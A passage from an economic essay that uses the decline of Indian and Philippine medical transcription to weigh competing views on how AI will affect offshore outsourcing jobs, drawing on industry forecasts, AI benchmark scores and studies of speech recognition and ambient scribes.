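Privacy could also be a reason to automate offshore work first. To reassure foreign customers, Indian outsourcing companies checked workers' identities biometrically, banned telephones, pens and paper from the workplace, and in some cases used computers that could not store files, according to Kshetri and Dholakia. A hospital running software on its own machines does not need these precautions. The advantage is smaller if the software sends recordings to an outside company's servers, and it disappears if a transcriptionist abroad still corrects the draft. Back-end speech recognition could therefore give a hospital faster reports while patients' records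 still go abroad.

The hospital, or the American company serving it, usually made this choice. Low wages protected Indian typists' jobs only as long as those customers cared mostly about price.

### Losing a path to growth

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, supply the theory for the last step, from jobs to whole economies. Poor countries have a comparative advantage in goods and services that need a lot of labour or natural resources, so they export these and import others. If AI reduces the need for labour, the price of their exports falls relative to the price of their imports, and a country can end up poorer even though the world as a whole produces more. A government can tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries on a comparable scale.

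Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that whether a new technology raises or lowers wages depends on whether it increases or reduces the demand for labour at the existing wage. In transcription, software that halves the labour per report reduces demand unless hospitals order more than twice as many reports. Hospitals had little reason to do so, because the number of reports they need depends mainly on how many patients they treat and what they must record about them, not on the price of a report. Total demand for transcriptionists should therefore have fallen. Indian demand could still rise for a time if work moved to India from American typists faster than software reduced it, and M\*Modal's offshore output was growing in 2011 and early 2012.

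Their conclusion is more cautious than the claim that offshore office work is automated first. They wrote before ChatGPT about labour-saving technology in general, and stress how uncertain its effects are. They think China may be among the winners. They also suggest that developing countries could use AI in services and agriculture as part of a new strategy to replace growth through factory exports.

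Dani Rodrik, an economist who studies how poor countries industrialise, is often cited on the same side. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of his position, factories now need too much capital and skill to employ as many people as they once did, so manufacturing no longer works as a general path out of poverty. He looks instead to local services such as shops, hotels and care work. The Center's commentary, not Rodrik, describes AI as "currently eating" the services that countries sell abroad. His argument makes the loss of outsourced office work more serious, since manufacturing is also becoming less of an alternative, but his remedy doesn't depend on that work.

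Mousa gives figures to show that it is getting harder for countries to develop through factory work. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, while employment in the industry stayed flat. Manufacturing's share of jobs began to fall in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $35,000 in today's dollars, but in India it began to fall at about $1,800. She also argues that exporters learn from demanding foreign customers. In one experiment, researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt. Those workshops earned 16–26 percent more profit and in time made better rugs with the same looms.

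Something similar seems to have happened in transcription. Kshetri and Dholakia argue that simpler outsourcing gave Indian companies the management habits and foreign contacts they needed for transcription, and many Philippine companies began with transcription before adding medical coding. If software takes over the simplest exported work, later entrants can't learn the business the way these companies did. This part of the argument is convincing even if the number of jobs involved is small.

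The claim about national growth depends on large numbers of jobs, so transcription is weak evidence for it. At its height, transcription employed little more than 1 percent of India's outsourcing workers, too few for its decline to have closed any country's path to growth. The argument has to rest on outsourced office and technology work as a whole, which by Mousa's figures employs 5.8 million people in India and 1.9 million in the Philippines. Even that is small beside the shortfall of 800 million jobs that the Center for Global Development expects in developing countries over the next decade, with or without AI. Exported services bring in foreign currency and train some workers, but they would never have employed most of the workforce.

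The fear also predates the current technology. MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017) called technology outsourcing India's only reliable source of new jobs over 30 years and warned that AI could wipe out the gains. Nine years later the industry employs more people than ever. The warning had no date, so it could still come true, but that also makes it of little use to a government planning its schools.

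Another objection is that poor countries may not lose even if machines take the work. *What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a standard trade model with two regions, a North rich in skilled labour and a South rich in unskilled labour. In the model, AI replaces only skilled workers. As it spreads, skilled pay falls everywhere, unskilled pay rises, and average wages in the two regions move closer together. The gap in total income still widens, because the profits go to whoever owns the AI. The essay assumes that the North owns 80 percent of the AI, and calculates that the South would need to own about two-thirds to keep the gap from widening.

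Indian transcriptionists, most of them graduates, would count as skilled workers in this model. They would lose, while a garment worker in Bangladesh might gain. But the model is static, as the essay acknowledges, and leaves out the development ladder, the chance for a country's workers and companies to move from simple exports to more valuable ones. Mousa worries most about the loss of that chance.

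## The view that outsourcing workers and firms adapt

Many people who run or advise outsourcing companies expect software to take over the simplest tasks, companies and their staff to move on to harder ones, and customers to buy new services from suppliers they already trust. Laurent Junique, chief executive of the call-centre company TDCX, gives an example in *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI* (Lim, 2025). Password resets once made up 10 to 15 percent of the calls that TDCX took for one airline. Software took over those calls long ago, and Junique says the industry has kept moving towards more complex work.

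### Why losing a task need not mean losing a job

This view also starts from the idea that automation takes over tasks before whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes this point about AI in general. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) calls the next step task recomposition, in which employers rebuild a job around the tasks that complement the software. A call-centre trainer near Manila told Lim about a similar change, in which software monitors each call and collects information for the agent, who solves the problem faster and has more time to sell the caller something.

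The airline example also shows a weakness in this argument. If password-reset calls took as long as the others, the airline needed 10 to 15 percent fewer agents once those calls stopped, even though probably nobody at TDCX spent the whole day on them. The agents it no longer needed kept their jobs only if TDCX found them other calls to answer.

Firms also still need people to correct mistakes and handle unusual cases. Tawil points out that when a system is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. Back-end speech recognition created this kind of checking job.

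Cheaper services can also attract more customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect of automation on employment depends on the economy, not the technology, because people may buy so much more of a cheaper service that it takes more workers to provide it. In transcription, hospitals had little use for extra reports. If free software halved the $4.00 of labour in a $7.00 report and the company passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 29 percent, to $5.00. Hospitals would then have had to order twice as many reports to keep the same number of transcriptionists busy. Demand for other services may respond more strongly to price. Tawil thinks demand is probably elastic in many professional services, though he doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

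Finally, a company can sell its customers a different service. Junique expects self-driving cars to bring TDCX new support calls, and perhaps car sales. Tawil notes that the computer boom created a large service industry, including the Indian companies TCS and Infosys, and expects AI to need people to install, test and monitor it. The Philippine companies that moved from transcription into medical coding did the same on a smaller scale.

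### How quickly organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the academic case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from people's decisions to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. Electricity is the usual precedent. According to Tawil, factories took more than 40 years to get the full benefit of it because their owners had to redesign the factory floor.

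In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an early estimate that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

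Transcription companies changed much faster than this. MedQuist almost doubled its use of speech recognition in about two years. Its customers hardly had to change anything, because they still sent recordings and received reports. One company could also decide how thousands of transcriptionists worked. Front-end speech recognition required more of hospitals, since every doctor had to learn to correct text. Slow organisational change therefore protects a hospital's own secretaries better than a contractor's transcriptionists. A contractor that charges by the line also has a strong incentive to reduce the labour in each line quickly.

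Even slow change can eliminate jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects future jobs to be radically different. Tawil reports that many people who expect gradual change still think customer service jobs will decline significantly within 15 years. Call handling, the core of Philippine outsourcing, employs 1.68 million workers, according to Quiambao (2026) in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*.

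### What transcription executives expected in 2016

Transcription executives were already arguing ten years ago that workers could adapt. For *Evolve or Be Left Behind*, an article in the magazine For The Record, Chapman (2016) interviewed the heads or operating chiefs of four American transcription companies. They accepted that there was less typing to do, but thought transcriptionists could stay in demand by learning to edit software drafts and work in electronic health records.

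Chris Foley, chief executive of iMedX, made the boldest prediction, that the need for people in the process "will never change". He argued that doctors had no time to correct drafts and would not do it. Transcriptionists are still part of the process, mostly as editors, but some doctors were already correcting their own text in 2016. In the same article, Chris Hopkins of Landmark Transcription blamed front-end speech recognition in particular for the falling demand for transcriptionists. Foley's prediction could hold even if every transcriptionist lost their job, because doctors might be the people who remain in the process.

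Bob McClelland of InfraWare was reassured by an official forecast that the number of transcription jobs would fall by only 3 percent by 2024. He had little reason to be, because the earlier official forecast had wrongly predicted rapid growth up to 2008. McClelland also expected a shortage of 90,000 doctors to increase the need for help with documentation. A shortage makes doctors' time more valuable, but hospitals can also save that time with an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

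Marilyn Trapani of Silent Type thought hospitals would notice the errors that doctors had no time to correct in reports, and so would need more transcriptionists. That would happen only if hospitals looked for the errors and decided that fixing them was worth a transcriptionist's pay. American transcription employment has long been declining, which suggests that few hospitals did so.

Hopkins said the people his company let go had "generally found other work". This was an employer's impression, with no figures on how many found work or what it paid. Brandy Ziesemer told Chapman that a Florida college closed its transcription course after the share of students who went straight into jobs fell from 100 percent to 50 percent around 2011. She said hospitals still hired people with transcription skills, but as editors.

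All four executives needed staff as well as customers. Foley complained that unhappy transcriptionists on message boards were putting off recruits by saying the industry was dying, and he urged happier colleagues to answer them.

### What industry and government bodies say now

The Indian software association NASSCOM now makes a similar case about AI. In June 2026 it said AI would strengthen India's technology services by creating work in data preparation, cybersecurity and AI agent management, according to IANS's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). It estimated that AI agents could create another $300–400 billion of potential spending worldwide by 2030, but did not say how much of that would go to India or how many people it would employ.

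By November, NASSCOM was more guarded. In a report described in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), it expected smaller businesses to order more custom software as it gets cheaper. But it also warned of "structural pressure" on call centres, a shrinking labour-cost advantage, clients taking work back in-house, and revenue growth "decoupling" from headcount. These warnings are somewhat credible because a trade association has little to gain from alarming its members' clients. However, NASSCOM may have hoped they would help it win government support. Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reported the same month that NASSCOM wanted the next national budget to commit to an AI scheme for the industry, initially for three years.

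NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, sets out two possible futures in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025. It says the outcome depends on whether India acts quickly, mainly by training people to build and use AI.

| Indian workforce | 2023 | 2031 without action | 2031 with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
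| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The better outcome depends partly on AI making offshoring easier. Software that translates speech or softens an accent could let Indian agents take calls that now go to people in or near the customer's own country. NITI Aayog also cites Klarna, which began rehiring human agents after admitting that relying on chatbots had lowered quality. The roadmap doesn't give the number rehired.

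Some of the roadmap's figures are less optimistic than they first appear. A foreword says India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs or create up to 4 million, but in the table the better outcome adds only 2 to 2.5 million jobs to the 2023 figure, and 4 million is the gap between the two outcomes. The roadmap also cites a World Economic Forum projection of 69 million new roles worldwide by 2027, alongside 83 million existing jobs facing disruption. If all of those existing jobs disappear, the net loss would be 14 million.

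NITI Aayog wrote the roadmap with NASSCOM and the consulting firm BCG, and its expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance. These companies benefit if clients believe India can adapt. The pessimistic figures are useful too, because they strengthen the roadmap's case for a national training programme.

In the Philippines, the outsourcing association IBPAP no longer makes headcount growth its top priority. Its outgoing president, Jack Madrid, said the strategy had shifted towards AI skills and higher-value work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). In July, the Chinese-language newspaper 菲律宾商报 reported that IBPAP had lowered its 2028 revenue and employment forecasts (*IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*, 2026). IBPAP represents about 400 companies, so its strategy is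 primarily meant to help those companies survive.

An earlier IBPAP survey, which Lim cites, found that 56 percent of companies were integrating AI and about 8 percent had cut headcount. The second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it is a share of companies rather than jobs and would exclude a company that stopped replacing people who left.

### Companies, jobs and workers

Statements like these often conflate three claims: that the industry will survive, that it will employ as many people as before, and that today's workers will keep decent jobs. But an industry can survive with fewer workers, or keep the same number but replace many of them.

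NITI Aayog's own assumptions allow the industry to grow while jobs disappear. It expects India's IT services industry to grow by 3 to 9 percent a year, and the price that clients pay per worker to rise by 5 to 8 percent a year. As a rough guide,

growth in jobs ≈ growth in revenue − growth in revenue per worker

If revenue grows by 3 percent a year and the price per worker by 8 percent, the number of jobs falls by almost 5 percent a year. Over six years, revenue rises by 19 percent while employment falls by about a quarter. Across the whole technology workforce, this would reduce 7.75 million jobs to about 5.8 million, close to the roadmap's pessimistic figure. With revenue growth of 9 percent and price growth of 5 percent, the total would rise to 9.7 million. Revenue grows in both cases, so revenue growth alone is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

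The same is true of the Philippines. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the industry's 2025 revenue at $40 billion, and *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that IBPAP expects $43.3–50.5 billion in 2028. That is growth of 2.7 to 8.1 percent a year. At the low end, employment would fall if revenue per worker rose by 3 percent a year, which is plausible for an industry trying to move into higher-value work. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows.

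Total employment reveals little about individual workers. NITI Aayog's roadmap describes Aman, a first-line technical support agent in Chennai whom AI could already replace "seamlessly", and suggests that he could move up to second- or third-line support. That may work for Aman, but support teams usually have fewer senior posts than junior ones, and the roadmap also predicts fewer layers and leaner teams. New entrants face a related problem. The Straits Times article argues that Philippine outsourcing employment is still growing but that the challenge lies in entry-level opportunities.

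A worker can also keep a job that gets worse. Foley told Chapman that transcription wages had stayed much the same for years while clients paid less, and he advised transcriptionists to consider becoming contractors because companies found employees' benefits expensive. A transcriptionist who becomes a contractor saves the company money but does the same work without the benefits. iMedX trained transcriptionists as medical coders, but it offered the course to employees who met certain criteria, which would seem to exclude contractors.

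Tawil's paper cites a study which found that Finnish companies that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 percent, partly because they used it to make new products. This supports the view that companies can adapt, but competitors may have lost some jobs as a result, and a company can grow without keeping the people whose tasks it automated. The paper's evidence on displaced workers is less encouraging. American telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the 1930s struggled to find new ones, and the effects of a past US retraining programme faded, partly because the new skills became obsolete too.

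## The view that transcription is a poor guide to today's AI

People doubt that transcription is a useful precedent for two opposite reasons. Pessimists argue that AI threatens far more jobs than speech recognition did. Speech recognition did one task and improved over decades, while AI can do many kinds of office work and improves within months, so the jobs that displaced workers would move to are also at risk. Optimists argue that transcription was an unusually fragile trade. It was a small product sold mainly to one country's health system, and federal payments for electronic records changed how that system kept its files.

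### Who makes each objection

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest version of the pessimistic argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares AI with farm machinery, which took over most farm work while the workers moved to factories. He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following that pattern, because he sees it as "a general labor substitute for humans" that will also be good at the new jobs. A transcriptionist who lost work in 2010 could train as a medical coder or apply to a call centre. On Amodei's account, a worker displaced now would find that AI could do those jobs too, and medical coding has already had layoffs.

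Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has a commercial interest in describing AI as powerful, though predicting mass unemployment is an unusual way to promote a product. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, has said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts Altman's forecast with continued growth in the Philippines.

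Amodei has since qualified his view, citing the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises demand, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process (Fortune, 2026). Transcription shows that a slow step does little to protect the people who do the other steps. In the notes Zhou and colleagues studied, waiting for the doctor's signature took up nearly all the time. Instant typing would have shortened the process by only about 4 percent but would still have eliminated the typing job.

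Hanney and Kim (2026), in *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World*, argue that forecasts must allow for workers, firms and countries that will "adapt, improvise and change in response". *AI and Jobs*, a study by the Indian economic research institute ICRIER, found "no evidence to support apocalyptic predictions" of large job losses in India's IT sector. But Hanney and Kim also find that employment of entry-level IT workers in India has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, and ICRIER found that entry-level hiring has slowed. Both studies are optimistic about outsourcing in general, so the case against transcription as a precedent has to rest on its size, its customers and the public money.

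### One task or many

Speech recognition turned speech into text. It did not change the work of claims processors or programmers, and even in transcription, people still had to edit the text.

AI now affects several of these jobs at the same time. 黄 (2026), in *AI冲击亚洲外包产业*, quotes Neeti Sharma, who runs the Indian staffing company TeamLease Digital. She says one person using AI can review and draft contracts that once took 30 people in a legal department. She also says AI can at least halve the time spent on insurance claims, and that two or three people can do the data entry of a team of ten. These examples come from an executive and are probably favourable. But the three services have different customers, so in the past a slump in one would have left the others hiring.

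Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI, reproduced in *From Worker to Thinker*, ranks computer programmers first, followed by customer service representatives and data entry workers. All three are common jobs in Indian or Philippine outsourcing. The same figures show that people use AI for much less than it could do, so exposure is a poor measure of jobs already lost.

### How quickly the software improves

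Engineers had worked on speech recognition since the 1950s, but in 2010 Kshetri and Dholakia described the automation of typing as a future development. Sixteen years later, American transcriptionists are still correcting drafts.

AI has improved much faster on the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. One project asks for a computer model of a client's engagement ring with a different centre stone. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

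The best score has therefore doubled about every three months. It can double only once more before it nears the maximum, so the trend is little help in predicting the years after that. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading 41.3 percent as the share of jobs that will disappear. The projects are one-off commissions, many of them in design and media, and call centre work is very different.

A smaller test shows that AI models still fall short on real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two averaged 65 percent, and argue that many benchmarks overstate practical ability because they favour tasks that are easy to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real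 work?*, a follow-up from later in 2026, Hong reports that none of the newer models Epoch tested met the standard it sets for employees. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but they come closer to a whole job than most tests do.

### Checking and correcting

How much labour AI saves depends partly on how long people spend checking its work. Suppose someone checks every piece and redoes the failures from scratch. Then

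labour needed = share of the original time spent checking + share of work that fails

The table applies this to the best scores on the Remote Labor Index. It assumes that checking takes a fifth of the original time, which is an invented figure. The March score comes from Tawil.

| Date | Best score | Labour needed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 118% |
| March 2026 | 4.2% | 116% |
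| July 2026 | 16.1% | 104% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 79% |

On these assumptions, using AI took more labour than it saved until some time after July, and by November it saved about a fifth of the labour. AI starts to save labour when its success rate exceeds the share of the original time spent checking. If checking took half the original time, even the November model would not be worth using. A long period with no effect on jobs could therefore end quickly, without any sudden jump in the technology.

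Speech recognition had to meet a lower standard, because an editor could correct a few wrong words and keep the rest of the draft. Software that rarely produced a perfect report could still save time, which helps explain why MedQuist adopted it so quickly. That software would have scored very low on a pass-or-fail test, so low scores on complete projects should not reassure people whose work an editor can correct piece by piece, such as translators or claims processors.

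People may also need to correct AI's work for longer than one would expect from the scores. Tawil cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that nearly two years of rapid progress, up to the end of 2025, made models only modestly more reliable. Amodei replies that AI companies find each weakness, collect examples of it and train the next model on them, often within months. The history of transcription supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since people have kept editing drafts for many years. But better speech recognition could not fix mistakes in medical reasoning, whereas a system that also had medical knowledge might catch a wrong dose as well as a misheard word.

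### The cost of adoption and who decides to buy

AI products, like back-end and front-end speech recognition, differ in how much their customers have to change. Amodei concedes that some businesses will take years to adopt AI. He expects start-ups to make adoption easier, or to take customers from businesses that adopt it too slowly.

Hunar.AI, an Indian start-up that sells voice agents for hiring, is an example. According to DT Next's *India’s giant outsourcing sector now at the mercy of AI*, it began as an ordinary recruitment company with 65 employees making calls, and trained its software on more than 4 million minutes of recordings. A staff of 65 who spent half their working time on the telephone would produce that much in about a year, and many call centres must have larger archives. Hunar.AI now has 45 recruiters, and its founder expects 25 or fewer even as the business grows. He also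 estimates that it has eliminated 1,000 jobs elsewhere, though a high figure helps him sell the product.

Hunar.AI has signed up 70 clients, which can replace an outsourcing company's work without its consent. In transcription, by contrast, CBay and MedQuist usually decided how to combine software with cheap labour. A transcription company could buy the software itself and stay in business, but a call-centre company may lose the whole contract if its client buys an AI agent directly.

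Outsourcing companies that charge by the hour also have different incentives from transcription companies. Software that saves hours reduces their income, so they have a reason to delay adopting it, and clients have a reason to bypass them. 虎嗅网's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026) describes clients demanding lower prices and taking some work back in-house. It also reports that 80 percent of business service contracts at TCS, one of India's largest technology companies, are now tied to results. Transcription companies had always charged for results, by the line, and they adopted software quickly. In this respect, transcription is becoming a better guide to outsourcing as contracts change.

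### A small trade with one main customer

The optimistic objection is right that medical transcription was tiny compared with India's outsourcing industry today. India's exports of software services reached $221.4 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year, according to 虎嗅网. That is more than 1,100 times ValueNotes' estimate of India's transcription revenue in 2006, before adjusting for inflation. These exports now equal 5.2 percent of India's economy, and business services another 3.3 percent, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). India's outsourcing industry grew while transcription declined, so losing a small trade need not mean that the wider industry shrinks.

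The point about customers is weaker, because India still depends on one country. The United States buys 54.1 percent of its software exports, according to 虎嗅网. But India's customers now include banks, retailers and manufacturers as well as hospitals. A change in how American doctors keep records could hurt nearly every transcription company at once, but it would barely affect a company that processes invoices for a shop.

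Public money may be the largest difference between the two cases. American banks and retailers don't seem to be getting a comparable federal subsidy to replace their outsourced staff. If the payments for electronic records caused much of transcription's decline, then speech recognition alone caused less of it than people suppose, and the decline overstates what software would do without subsidies. But governments can also speed up adoption without subsidies. Reuters found that India's government is encouraging rapid use of AI, betting that enough new work will appear for the workers it displaces.

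### What would count for or against each objection

The two objections lead to different predictions about outsourcing.

| What to look for | If the pessimistic objection is right | If the optimistic objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Services that shrink | Several at once, with unrelated customers | A few, mainly where rules or public funding also change |
| Displaced workers | Few openings in other office work, and falling pay there | Most find other outsourced or office work |
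| Timing | Within about five years across most services | Different in each industry, with no common deadline |

If the optimistic objection is right, American hospitals should have cut back on dictation mainly when they adopted electronic records, whether or not speech recognition had improved by then.

A fall in call-centre jobs alone would fit both views, since it could be the start of a wider decline or another isolated case like transcription. Slower hiring of beginners is also ambiguous, unless it spreads to many services and the beginners cannot find office work elsewhere. Current growth counts somewhat against the boldest forecasts, since The Straits Times notes that people expected Philippine outsourcing to be among the first industries to suffer. It does not yet refute Amodei, who wrote that AI was probably not displacing jobs at the time and whose five-year forecast period has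 not ended. In the New York Times article that DT Next republished, the investor Deedy Das says he is surprised that Indian workers have not been replaced faster but calls it "a matter of time", a prediction that cannot be proved wrong because it has no date.

### What one case can and cannot establish

The single case of transcription is enough to show that software can take over most of the typing in a job that requires medical knowledge, and that a company can expand its offshore output while it automates. It also disproves any claim that specialised vocabulary or low wages will always prevent automation.

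A single case can also show that a forecast was wrong, as transcription did with NASSCOM's prediction of rapid job growth. Forecasts can be too pessimistic as well. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that the research company HfS expected India to lose a net 480,000 jobs to automation by 2021. DT Next now puts the industry at more than 6 million workers, so any such loss was either temporary or never happened.

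But one case is not enough to estimate a rate of job loss. If only one in 20 offshore services ever collapsed because of automation, a service picked at random would have a 5 percent chance of being one of them. By the usual statistical standard, one collapse in one trial therefore rules out only rates below about 5 percent, and any rate from there to 100 percent remains possible.

Another problem is that people cite transcription because so much of the typing disappeared. Call handling also moved abroad and lost simple tasks to software, but it is still a large employer in the Philippines, which makes it a less dramatic precedent. Without official counts, nobody can calculate a reliable rate of job loss even for Indian transcriptionists.

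## What made the work shrink

Nobody officially counted Indian transcriptionists, but the US government counted American ones, and their jobs fell from about 102,000 in 2000 to 42,000 in 2025. Software let each transcriptionist finish more reports, doctors began to write more of their own notes, and companies sent work abroad. From 2011 the federal government also paid doctors and hospitals to use electronic records. These changes overlapped, so separating their effects requires some calculation.

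### From typing to ambient scribes

With each new technology, one piece of human work disappeared and someone had to take on what remained.

| Stage | Human step that disappears | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full typing | None | Transcriptionist types and checks, doctor signs |
| Back-end speech recognition | Most of the typing | Transcriptionist corrects the draft, doctor signs |
| Front-end speech recognition | The transcriptionist's correction | Doctor corrects and signs |
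| Templates and menus | Dictation, at least for part of the note | Doctor clicks, types and signs |
| Ambient scribe | Composing the note | Doctor checks the draft and signs |

In 2000, a medical transcriptionist's job was typing. The official definition in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) begins with the use of transcribing machines, headsets and foot pedals. The bureau says some American transcriptionists still work this way.

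Back-end speech recognition reduced typing, but transcriptionists still had to listen to the recordings. Cheryl Doudican, who ran the records department at Mercy Health Center in Oklahoma City, said in *Loud and Clear* (Gates, 2007) that the software caught anywhere from 20 percent to nearly all of a doctor's words. Her staff still played every dictation from start to finish. A manager at a Massachusetts hospital said her staff typed automatically but had to concentrate when they edited. Doctors often didn't know the hospital had changed anything.

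Front-end speech recognition removed the transcriptionist and the wait for her transcript. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) describes a small study in which two emergency doctors got finished charts in under four minutes instead of about 40, though they spent about as long dictating as before. Other doctors took longer to dictate. Sheila Sund, who worked at a hospice in Oregon, told Gates that a paragraph she used to dictate in 30 to 40 seconds now took about a minute, and that she had to speak the punctuation aloud.

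The doctor's extra time can cost more than the transcription. Suppose a doctor's time is worth $150 an hour. At Michigan's price, a typical report cost $7.00 to transcribe, so three extra minutes of corrections, worth $7.50, would cancel the saving. But a hospital pays nothing extra when a salaried doctor stays late, so it could cut its transcription budget this way without becoming more efficient.

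Templates reduced the work further, because a doctor who ticks boxes makes no recording to transcribe. Paul Logan, a nurse practitioner who helped clinics install electronic records, told MIT Technology Review (2011) that doctors found pointing and clicking annoying and ended up recording less detail.

With an ambient scribe, the doctor no longer has to compose a note for someone else to type. The software records the conversation between doctor and patient, turns it into text, picks out what matters clinically and arranges it as a draft note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, points out that the software therefore interprets the visit as well as transcribing it, so it can leave out a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. Catching these errors nearly always falls to the doctor. In simulations that *For the record*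 reviews, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

The time savings measured so far are modest. The largest study in the 2026 review followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted an ambient scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per patient, or 28 percent, in one emergency department. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found a saving of 43 seconds per consultation, but no change in the length of consultations. Before-and-after figures can exaggerate the effect. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study of 3,442 doctors in which users cut their time on each note from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, but colleagues without the software went from 5.0 to 4.7, so users saved only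 about 12 seconds more per note than their colleagues.

All of these studies measure doctors' time, because by then doctors were writing most of these notes themselves. Ambient scribes mainly take over work that templates and front-end speech recognition had already moved from transcriptionists to doctors. *Beyond human ears* describes one health system where more than 7,000 doctors used them for over 2.5 million visits in 14 months, which is only about 25 visits per doctor a month. Ambient scribes may be taking some of the remaining transcription jobs now, but they arrived too late to explain why more than 40 percent of the jobs had gone by 2016.

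### How much faster editing was

Correcting a software draft can be slower than typing from scratch. The best early test, *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid* (Mohr, Turner and colleagues, 2003), randomly assigned dictations from two specialties to ordinary typing or to software followed by editing. Endocrinology secretaries were 87 percent as productive when editing drafts as when typing. In psychiatry, transcriptionists managed 63 percent of their typing output and secretaries 56 percent, according to the figures in Johnson and colleagues' review. The review's introduction nevertheless cites the trial as evidence of improved productivity, when the trial found the opposite.

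Hospitals that bought later systems reported gains, though none ran a trial. Mercy Health Center cut its cost from an estimated 18 cents a line to 11 to 12 cents over two years. In one pay period it spent $36,699 on 289,929 lines, or 12.7 cents each. If the whole saving came from faster work at the same hourly pay, transcriptionists produced 42 to 64 percent more lines an hour. That probably overstates the gain, since Mercy also stopped paying for overtime and outside contractors, who had cost it $20,000 to $60,000 a month.

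Jordan Hospital in Massachusetts produced an extra 14,000 lines a month within two months of switching on the software. A full-time typist usually produces 5,000 lines a week, so the gain was about two-thirds of one typist's output. Poudre Valley Health System in Colorado reported that discharge summaries took 30 days in 2005 and less than two by September 2006. The software arrived in February 2006, but the time had already fallen to about 23 days in January, so part of the improvement had another cause.

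Not every report went through the software, which limits the effect on a whole company. If *s* is the share of work that the software drafts, and *e* is the time needed to edit a report as a fraction of the time needed to type it, then

output per worker, compared with typing everything = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* × *e*)

At the end of 2010, MedQuist's software drafted 76 percent of the company's transcription volume. At that share, output per worker would have risen by half if editing a draft took about 56 percent as long as typing the report from scratch. If editing had been as slow as Mohr and colleagues found it to be in endocrinology, where it took longer than typing, output per worker would have fallen by 10 percent.

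A gain of half is therefore plausible for the better systems of the late 2000s, but nobody measured it across the country. MedQuist's accounts give some indirect support. The company told investors that its gross margin rose from 32 or 34 percent (the filing gives both figures) in late 2008 to 36 percent in late 2010, even though it had cut its prices. Its cost per line must have fallen faster than its prices, but cheaper labour in India also contributed to that.

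### Paying doctors to use electronic records

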